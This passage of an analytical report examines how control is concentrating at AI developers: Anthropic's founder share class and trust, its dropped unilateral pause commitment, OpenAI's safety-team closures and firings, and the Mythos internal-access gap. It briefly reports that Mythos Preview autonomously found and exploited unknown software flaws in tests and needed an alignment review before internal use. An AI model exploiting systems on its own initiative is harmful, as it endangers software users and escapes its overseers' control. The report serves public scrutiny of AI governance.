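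If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A votes. If a fraction p of Class A votes favours a resolution, the total in favour is 0.499p + 0.501p = p, so the Class A holders decide the matter as if Class F did not exist. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority unless someone abstains, so the rule will matter mostly after a founder leaves, when the remaining six could split three to three.

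Founders can lose their membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving "cause" for removal. As founders leave, the majority needed for a decision falls from four of seven to two of three. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Class F ends only once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Two people could therefore control 50.1% of the vote for years. The September draft counted founders "or their successors", which could prolong the arrangement.

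The founders can keep this power while owning very little of the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. If they all do, their combined stake will fall to about 2%, but they will still have 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say. Selling more stock to the public does not dilute Class F either.

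### How many people each decision takes

The trust would elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and four founders can elect the other three. The trust's four current trustees are Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat is empty. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. If they decide by simple majority, three people can elect or remove most of the board.

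Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Its strongest power is indirect, through its four directors, who can dismiss the chief executive without any other director's vote. But they need all four seats filled to do so, and Jay Kreps, whom the trust had appointed, resigned in May. His seat was still vacant on 7 October, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors from the trust, three from stockholders, and a charter that lets the chief executive break ties unless he has a conflict of interest. Amodei and the two other stockholder-elected directors could therefore carry an ordinary board vote. The trust's three remaining directors could not have dismissed him without another director's vote.

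Even with a full board, a dismissal might not settle who controls the company. Reuters's list of grounds for leaving Founder LLC does not include dismissal without cause, so Amodei could presumably remain one of its seven members, and three other founders could join him in voting him back onto the board. OpenAI's experience in 2023 also suggests that the staff would strongly influence the outcome.

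Selling the company takes more people. Under Delaware's default rule, the board and the holders of a majority of the outstanding votes must approve a merger, which means at least four directors and four founders. Both Amodeis are founders and directors, so the smallest group has six people, or five if another founder takes the third stockholder-elected seat. If the board is full, at least one of the four directors must be one the trust chose. Three trustees could try to prevent a sale by replacing the trust's directors, and the charter in force before the listing gives the trust advance notice when a majority of the shares is about to change hands.

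### Whether the founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The share classes support the first claim, since four founders can decide any general stockholder vote. The second claim is harder to establish because Class F has no vote on the trust's directors. The founders could not replace those directors, so they would have to change or end the trust's powers.

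Removing the trust by amending the charter would be hard. In Delaware the board must propose the amendment, and a class of stock gets its own vote on any change that would harm its special rights. The trust elects most of the board and owns all of Class T, so it has two chances to block such a change. loops found a similar barrier in the pre-listing charter, which required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes to convert Class T into ordinary shares. From this, loops inferred that any way of removing the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

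Other accounts suggest that investors can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that pointed out a "kill switch", the ability of a supermajority of investors to terminate the trust. An earlier critique on the website AI Lab Watch, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abrogate the trust on terms that outsiders could not see.

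Class F changes who could use a power of this kind. If the supermajority is a share of all votes, outside investors can no longer reach it without the founders, and the founders cannot reach it alone. With 50.1% of the vote, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of all Class A votes, to reach two-thirds. If a rule let employees supply the missing consent, the founders would not have to ask the public. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that the employees' class would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections. Both descriptions fit Mowshowitz's reading, which is probably right, but they do not establish what majority of employees the founders would need.

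On that reading, the trust is well protected from investors but much less protected from founders who have the staff's support. How well the need for employees' agreement works as a check depends on who the employees are. Some joined because of Anthropic's stated concern for safety and might resist an attack on the trust. But management hires and fires them, and the letter at OpenAI shows that a staff can side almost unanimously with a chief executive. If AI eventually replaced most employees, Class E would keep the same formal power, but the founders would have far fewer people to persuade.

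| Decision after the listing | Smallest group that can settle it |
|---|---|
| Elect or remove the trust's four directors | Three trustees |
| Elect the other three directors | Four founders |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Four directors, all of whom could be the trust's |
| Sell the company | Five or six people, including four founders and normally one of the trust's directors |
| Change the trust's powers with its consent | Eight or nine people under Delaware's default rules; more if other classes must approve |
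| Change the trust's powers without its consent | Four founders and enough employees to carry Class E, if Mowshowitz is right |

The figures for a full board apply if simple majorities are enough. The eight or nine people in the fifth row are the five or six who could approve a sale plus three trustees.

### What the filing changed and what it revealed

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Amodei personally owned about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. Without special shares, the founders would have needed the support of many other stockholders.

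The listing gives the founders control of one board seat that investors used to fill, a smaller change than one would expect from the 50.1% figure. Before the listing, common stockholders elected the two Amodeis, and preferred stockholders, who are mainly investors, elected Yasmin Razavi. After it, Founder LLC decides all three seats. Investors had also lost some influence earlier. Previous versions of the charter required either the investors' director or 61% of the board (five of seven directors) to approve certain matters, but loops found no such rule in the latest version.

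More significantly, four people will be able to decide everything else that stockholders vote on, which once took a majority spread across investors, employees and founders. Most of the people who lose influence are outside Anthropic, so the change removes an external check on insiders more than it reduces the number of influential insiders. It still concentrates legal authority. Outsiders could see the change coming because the press reported the plan in August, two months before the filing and before Anthropic had issued the share.

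The trust is older, and the filing mostly clarified an existing arrangement. Anthropic had promised that the trust would eventually elect a majority of the board, and announced on 14 April 2026 that the trust had done so. That majority lasted less than six weeks, because Kreps stepped down on 22 May. Even close observers had trouble telling which group had a majority. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston first inferred that the trust had appointed Chris Liddell, because the announced majority required it, and then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. loops later concluded by elimination that the trust had appointed Liddell. The S-1 confirms who elects whom after the listing.

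The trust's membership has changed more than its powers. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of its first trustees. Kingston noted in the summer that the trust's AI safety specialists had left, and that the remaining members seemed better suited to dealing with foreign policy and economic disruption than with the risk of losing control of AI. Stubbs, who has advised the US government on national security, has since joined, but Mowshowitz still regards the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its membership matters because the trust would become much more powerful if the founders left and Class F lapsed.

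### Protecting a mission or entrenching a group

Anthropic argues that it needs this structure because ordinary investors would push it to put profit ahead of safety. In the filing, it warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests over the short, medium or long term. It also says it chose not to build some products, such as image and video generators, so that it could use the compute for research and safety. On this account, the founders need votes that they keep even if they give away their wealth, and the trust exists to check the founders. Their pledge to give away 80% of their equity fits this account well, since people who mainly wanted money would be unlikely to make it.

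The pledge is weaker evidence against a desire for control, because Class F lets the founders give away the money and keep the votes. Seven colleagues, most of them executives, will be able to defeat any proposal from the stockholders for as long as enough of them stay. The trust, the other mission-minded body, meets part-time and chooses directors, while the founders run the company every day and may be able to end the trust's powers with their employees' help. Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research and that it gives a small group authority over Claude. Both can be true, since protecting founders from investors entrenches them whatever their motives are.

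The existence of a special share class is poor evidence about motives. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. If companies that are not concentrating control adopt such classes at that rate, 48%, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.48, or about 2.1, even if every company that is concentrating control adopts them. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that a company is concentrating control would move to at most 34% after learning that it has such a class. The ceiling could be somewhat higher, because some of Ritter's 15 companies may have been concentrating control.

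The particular terms are more informative than the existence of Class F. They are evidence against one-person control at Anthropic, because a chief executive seeking personal control would have little reason to share the votes with six colleagues, let the public decide when they deadlock, or leave most board seats to a trust. They are weaker evidence against control by a small, cohesive group, because the seven have stayed together since leaving OpenAI and nobody has seen them vote against one another. A useful test will be whether the trust keeps its seats filled with directors prepared to oppose the founders.

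### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic made a governance change that didn't involve shares when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever it lacked the safety measures required for a model's capabilities, regardless of what competitors did. The new version drops that unilateral pause and separates the measures Anthropic commits to taking alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises instead to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It may still delay a model, but a finding that safeguards have fallen short no longer requires it to stop.

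Mowshowitz found the same position in the S-1. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but carry out the rest of its proposals for slowing AI development only if the industry acts together.

The old commitment made it harder for a few people to continue if safeguards fell short, because Anthropic would have had to change the policy first. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have proposed the change, and the board would have had to approve it after consulting the trust. With a simple majority of seven directors, this would have required five people, namely the officer and four directors including the chief executive. Under the new text, continuing probably requires only the chief executive and the officer. McCandlish and then Kaplan have served as the officer, so the two people required would both be members of Founder LLC.

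In practice, the number may not have fallen from five to two, because the same two executives already judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They could therefore have avoided a pause without breaking the rule. The board could also, evidently, remove the commitment when it became inconvenient. The trust could not have vetoed the removal, since the policy entitled it only to be consulted and its appointees did not become a majority of the board until two months later.

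Kaplan argued that it would not help for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued. A company with widely shared control could easily have reached the same conclusion, so the change is little evidence of whether anyone at Anthropic was seeking more power. But Anthropic could now decide to continue despite inadequate safeguards with fewer people's agreement and fewer public traces, because nobody would first need to amend a published policy.

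### One-person control at xAI and Meta

At two other AI developers, one person can win a stockholder vote alone. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, SpaceX published its IPO filing on 20 May and aimed to list on 12 June. Before the merger, Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. In the report that Ya Libnan reproduced, Reuters says the listing concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic plans to spread it among seven people.

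Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of the shares in Meta, which develops the Muse models, but has about 61% of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Other stockholders can propose changes but cannot pass them if he opposes them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting stockholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. The outside pressure that led to the agreement did not come from a stockholder vote.

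Once one person has a majority of the votes, governance indicators are at their maximum, and a filing could hardly reveal a further rise in control. If Zuckerberg's share of the vote rose from 61% to 65%, the number of people needed for a majority would still be one. He would gain new power only if his share passed a higher threshold, such as two-thirds for some special resolution. A filing could still reveal a fall in control, for example if Musk sold enough shares to lose his majority.

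A year without a governance change is therefore stronger evidence at some companies than at others. Suppose a developer with dispersed votes has a 60% chance of going a year without a change if control is concentrating and a 90% chance if it is not. A quiet year then has a likelihood ratio of two-thirds and lowers a 20% estimate that control is concentrating to about 14%. At a company where one person already controls the votes, a quiet year is almost certain in both cases, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate stays at about 20%. A forecaster who counted only changes would worry more about Anthropic, where the rules changed several times in 2026, than about Meta, where one person was in control throughout.

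Even after one person holds legal control of a company, access to its models and command of its research can become more concentrated. At xAI, the most visible sign of this was the loss of the founding team. Musk founded the company in 2023 with eleven others. Kyle Kosic left for OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025. Greg Yang, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba followed in early 2026, and the remaining five had reportedly left by the end of March. By comparison, all seven members of Anthropic's Founder LLC are still at Anthropic after more than five years.

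The departures had several ordinary explanations. Babuschkin left to start an investment firm, Yang cited illness, and the merger with SpaceX gave others a natural time to leave. Musk said in March that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it. None of the eleven had enough votes to stop him, but he had some reason to listen to them because they were hard to replace. Their successors owe their positions to him. The exits are therefore better evidence of growing effective control than a change in his already large voting majority would be. But now that all eleven have left, this indicator is also of little use for detecting further increases in his control.

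## Departures from OpenAI's safety teams

Since May 2024 OpenAI has closed three teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI or on the company's mission, and all four people who led them have left. Outsiders can easily observe such exits because the people are well known and often explain publicly why they left. The exits are much harder to interpret than a share filing, because people often leave technology companies and few of those who left OpenAI's safety teams had the power to block the company's decisions.

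### Three closures and a disputed fourth

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Both leaders left in May 2024, six months after Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman. Fortune (2024) noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner had left before them, reportedly fired for leaking. OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier.

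The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the team had worked on policies to help both the company and society at large. A month earlier, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, which lasted 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that Achiam would become OpenAI's "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July.

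The same month, OpenAI put its safety teams under its research organisation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems for two years, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company for less than a year.

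The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each cover one subject, such as biological or cyber risk. OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI but now works on AI systems that improve themselves.

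In October, David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and published his reasons. The same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust.

### Advisers and vetoes

Closing a safety team shrinks the minimal winning coalition, the smallest group that has to agree to a release, only if the team could veto releases rather than just advise on them. The table lists what each team did and what it could block. It also includes the board committee that Altman set up later in May 2024.

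| Body | Period | Work | What it could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Research on controlling superhuman AI | No known power over releases; it depended on management for compute |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Policy advice | No known power |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Explaining the mission and checking operations against it | No known power |
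| Preparedness | Late 2023 to July 2026, or still in existence according to OpenAI | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | Its findings could count against a release, but others probably made the decision |
| Safety and Security Committee | Since May 2024 | Recommendations at first, later oversight | Releases, since it gained the power to halt them |

Data Phoenix described the Mission Alignment team's second task as ensuring that internal operations were consistent with the mission. That task could have given the team real influence, but with only six or seven members, it would have needed management to act on its findings.

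On this evidence, OpenAI closed advisory teams while its one body with a clear veto grew stronger. When the Safety and Security Committee started, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead it and that it would make recommendations. The committee now has a chair from outside management and can halt a release. Someone who counted only safety teams would have missed this change and concluded that the checks on management were steadily disappearing.

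The committee has part-time members and no known staff, so it still needs people inside the company to tell it what a model can do. If a single team assesses catastrophic risk and reports separately from the researchers who build the models, the committee can ask that team for its opinion. If safety staff report to a research executive, that executive may settle their disagreements with the researchers before the committee hears about them. The committee would keep its formal veto but have less reason to use it.

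Chen argued the opposite in his memo, saying that closer integration would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. The Next Web's August article makes a similar case for splitting up Preparedness, on the grounds that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten and that the people who build a system often understand it best. OpenAI's behaviour since then gives this view some support. In early August the company slowed development of its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. Around the start of October it shelved the launch of another model, Astra, which had failed its safety tests. Somebody at OpenAI could still stop a release, but the company has not said who made the August decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was one executive or a larger group.

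### The promise of 20% of the compute

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to this, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. It got far less in the company's ordinary budget, which management reviewed every quarter. The team could also ask for "flex" compute between reviews, but management routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

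OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the pledge. Altman and Greg Brockman had already answered Leike, who had complained when he left that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model, and argued for rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. They did not say whether the team had received the pledged 20% of compute.

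The pledge was vague enough that OpenAI could have disputed the accusation. One source told Kahn that nobody explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have kept its word while giving very little to a team that closed after ten months. But after dissolving the team, OpenAI could no longer give the rest to the people it had promised it to, and on any reading it is hard to see why management kept refusing the smaller requests.

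The promise covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not 20% of everything it would ever buy, so it would take up a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If total compute doubled every year, that share would fall to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. Management was therefore refusing to give up a share of compute that was likely to shrink, although chips were scarce at the time and other teams probably went short too.

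A broken promise of compute can be better evidence of who holds control than a resignation. People resign for a mix of reasons, many unrelated to the company, and they choose which ones to make public. Management repeatedly allocates compute, and this is one of its main ways of directing research. OpenAI's public pledge also gave outsiders a standard for judging the result. The team was led by a co-founder and had been publicly promised compute, yet it could not get the chips it asked for. This suggests that its leaders were not among the people whose agreement determined how OpenAI used its compute.

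That describes who had control in early 2024, but internal concentration is a change in who has it. Five sources told Kahn that the compute shortage got worse after the board's attempt to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after it, and the team lost the only member with enough standing in the company to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. If the five are right, the group of people who could influence compute had lost at least one important member, whereas the other account implies that Superalignment never had much influence to lose. Given the five accounts and the innocent explanation that chips were scarce, a likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable. Someone who had put the probability that control was concentrating at 20% would then raise it to 33%.

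A serious practical weakness of the indicator is that outsiders could not see it until the team had gone. They learned of the pledge in July 2023, but anonymous sources did not reveal the refusals until ten months later.

### What leavers said and what they were free to say

Some people who left described a dispute over safety. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later helped to write AI 2027, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), had written the safety reports for 12 launches. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reported that he wanted AI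 companies to copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Robinson also told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken". These accounts are evidence about how careful OpenAI is, but a company can be careless however many people control it.

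Complaints about a lack of influence bear more directly on control. They include Leike's remarks about compute and those of Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reported that she cited changes in the culture and in the ability to do safety work when she resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned in March 2026 on what she called principle. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that she objected to how OpenAI had gone ahead with a partnership with the US Department of Defense. Her exit suggests that a senior engineer could do little about the deal except leave, although the head of robotics at most companies would have no say in a defence contract.

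Others joined competitors or started companies. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, joined Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. These moves may still be a warning sign, because people are more likely to accept an outside offer when nobody takes their advice. But OpenAI also lost people who didn't work on safety, including at least seven researchers who went to Meta in 2025.

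Until May 2024 OpenAI also gave departing employees a strong reason to keep quiet. According to Kahn's account of the terms, which the news site Vox had exposed, they had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. They would lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign, and could lose them if they broke the agreement. Altman said he had not known about the clause that let OpenAI reclaim shares and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said the company had never used the clause and was changing its paperwork. He also invited former employees who were worried about what they had signed to contact him directly, which was probably awkward for anyone who wanted to criticise him.

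The threat could suppress criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose six people leave with serious concerns, and each has a 50% chance of speaking publicly if free to do so. The chance that all six stay silent is 0.5⁶, or under 2%, so silence would be strong evidence that they were not worried. If the agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 10%, the chance that all six stay silent rises to 0.9⁶, or 53%, and silence becomes very weak evidence. The lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that exits from OpenAI before May 2024 were harmless. Anyone who did complain was risking money, which makes the complaint more credible.

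### How many exits to expect

Kahn put Superalignment at about 25 people when it closed, not counting its two leaders. OpenAI does not publish attrition rates for its teams. At an assumed rate of 15% a year, a team of 25 would lose 3.75 people a year on average, and the chance of at least one leaving would be 1 − 0.85²⁵, or 98%. Because at least one resignation is almost certain even if nothing is wrong, its likelihood ratio as evidence of a problem cannot exceed 1/0.98, or 1.02.

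A count of exits therefore can't show whether attrition was unusual unless we also know how many people could have left. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Kahn counted at least six safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the preceding months. At 15% annual attrition, a group of 27 would lose about four people a year, so eight exits from that group would be twice the expected number. But the six researchers came from different teams, and if OpenAI had 55 people in comparable jobs, the same rate would produce about eight exits a year.

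Kokotajlo's estimate avoids this difficulty because it is a proportion. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his view that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. In a team of 25, that would be about 12 people. If each person had an independent 15% chance of leaving within the year, the chance of losing 12 or more would be about one in 10,000. Even at 30%, a high rate for most employers, it would be about 4%.

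If Kokotajlo's figure is roughly right, ordinary attrition is a poor explanation for the departures. But the figure came from him alone, and he had quit over safety several months before he gave it. It also depends on who counts as working on AGI safety, since many other OpenAI staff work on the safety of its current products. The figure does not show how many people OpenAI hired or reassigned to replace those who left, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that he could not speak for everyone's reasons.

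The calculation also assumes that people decided to leave independently, but they clearly did not. Colleagues follow a leader they admire, closing a team prompts its members to look for other jobs, and a rival hiring alignment researchers usually wants several. A high number of departures can rule out coincidence, but it cannot show whether the common cause was a loss of influence over decisions or an unusually strong job market.

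### Exits at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quoted his open letter, in which he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not say which actions he meant or why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left the same week.

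One vague resignation is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's series of closures and exits. Leike and Schulman also both left OpenAI for Anthropic, and people rarely move to a company where they expect to have less influence. But Anthropic's staff may be less likely to quit over safety for reasons that have little to do with how widely the company shares control. Many joined because they agreed with its leaders, and those who own shares had money at stake in the coming IPO. Neither reason would prevent a small group from taking control of the company, and agreement with the founders could make it easier.

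Public resignations over safety have been less prominent at Google DeepMind. This is only weak reassurance, because DeepMind is part of a much larger company and a reorganisation there may attract less attention than one at OpenAI. Ranking the three companies by their number of critical farewell letters would partly measure how closely reporters follow each one.

### Staff who stay and speak

Company leaders probably still have to take employees who disagree with them into account if those employees stay and say so in public. In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers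 on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by early August.

The number of signers is impressive, and nobody could organise such a letter at a company that had successfully silenced its staff. But the signers were not opposing their employers. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted help building tools to slow down if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. Altman was making similar remarks at the time, saying after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

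An employee who signs a letter alongside the chief scientist takes little risk, so the letter does not show whether staff could resist a decision that their leaders wanted. OpenAI's employees had shown their collective power in November 2023, but they were supporting their chief executive. A company where control was becoming concentrated could have produced nearly as many signatures. If such a letter is 80% as likely when control is concentrating as when it is not, it lowers a 20% estimate of the probability of concentration only to about 17%.

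In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who wrote to the company's safety oversight groups about their dismissals and their concerns. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, believed the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

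Outsiders cannot judge who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information was involved. Any company, including one with a strong board, may dismiss people who mishandle confidential material. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If other employees conclude that talking to an outside evaluator could get them fired, fewer will do it, whatever the true reason for the dismissals. Silence from OpenAI's staff would then be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, as it was when departing employees were afraid of losing their shares.

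### What makes an exit informative

The departures in the summer of 2026 show that timing is useful but limited evidence. Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Bakalar all left within about six weeks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy; Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer; and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left in the same period. Simo had health reasons, and Axios reported that company strategy drove the changes, with one source describing them as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. If only safety staff had left, the departures would have been stronger evidence that management was removing internal critics.

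The wider turnover may be a better sign of concentrating control than the safety exits. Axios also reported that Brockman was becoming more involved at every level and building a new leadership team, in what a source called "founder mode". As at xAI, newcomers owe their positions to whoever hired them. If a co-founder is choosing the replacements for several independent senior people at once, effective control may be narrowing even though every post is filled.

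Seniority matters because senior people usually have influence beyond their job title. Without Sutskever, Superalignment apparently lacked its best advocate in the competition for compute, and its other 25 members could not make up for his absence. Robinson was less senior, but he wrote reports that outsiders relied on. His exit could reduce what the public learns even if it doesn't change who makes decisions. The best check is whether the reports on OpenAI's next few launches become shorter or vaguer.

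A departure is also more informative if the person's formal role is eliminated. Heidecke had an interim successor immediately, and by mid-August OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety, so his departure alone warrants a likelihood ratio close to 1. The simultaneous move of safety under research warrants a higher ratio, perhaps 1.5, because it changed who settles disagreements. OpenAI also closed Brundage's team when he left, but that team's role had been advisory. Superalignment combined more of these features than any other case. Two senior leaders left in the same week, and the company had already failed to deliver the resources it promised. Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist and John Schulman took over Leike's alignment work, but the team and its leadership posts were eliminated. A ratio between 2 and 3 for the whole episode, including the broken pledge, would raise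 a 20% estimate to between 33% and 43%.

When several people resign over the same management decision, an outsider has observed one decision and its consequences, so it would be a mistake to assign each resignation its own likelihood ratio and multiply them. If eight people leave because of a decision to close a team, and each exit gets a ratio of 1.5, the product is almost 26, which would raise the estimate from 20% to 86%.

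None of the safety staff who have left OpenAI so far were known to have a veto over releases. The Safety and Security Committee has that power, so if Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano resigned from it, that would be a stronger sign of concentrating control than most of the departures since 2024. The sign would be stronger still if the OpenAI Foundation left the seat empty or gave it to someone who also sits on the company's board.

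## Claude Mythos and the gap between internal and released models

From late February to early June 2026, Anthropic's staff used an AI model more capable than any the company offered to the general public. Anthropic published the start date, so outsiders can measure the gap in days. The gap is worth measuring because Forethought expects exclusive access to the strongest systems to let leaders act with fewer people's cooperation. But the gap is between the company and the public, so it would be the same length whether thousands of employees or only a few executives could use the better model.

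### How Claude Mythos reached the public

Early results from training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be much stronger than Anthropic's previous models. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic was worried enough to spend 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment (how well it does what its developers intend) before giving staff wide access. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems, and had never held such a review before. The review went well, and staff began using an early version on 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

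Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April and said it would not make the model generally available, largely because attackers could use its cybersecurity skills. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require these restrictions. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos* that the only earlier model to start out with no public release at all was OpenAI's GPT-2.

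Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions describes them as having the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview.

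| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Wide internal use of an early Mythos Preview begins | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Staff, and partners for cybersecurity only |
| Early June | Project Glasswing expands | Staff, and about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public for Fable 5; staff and partners for Mythos 5 |
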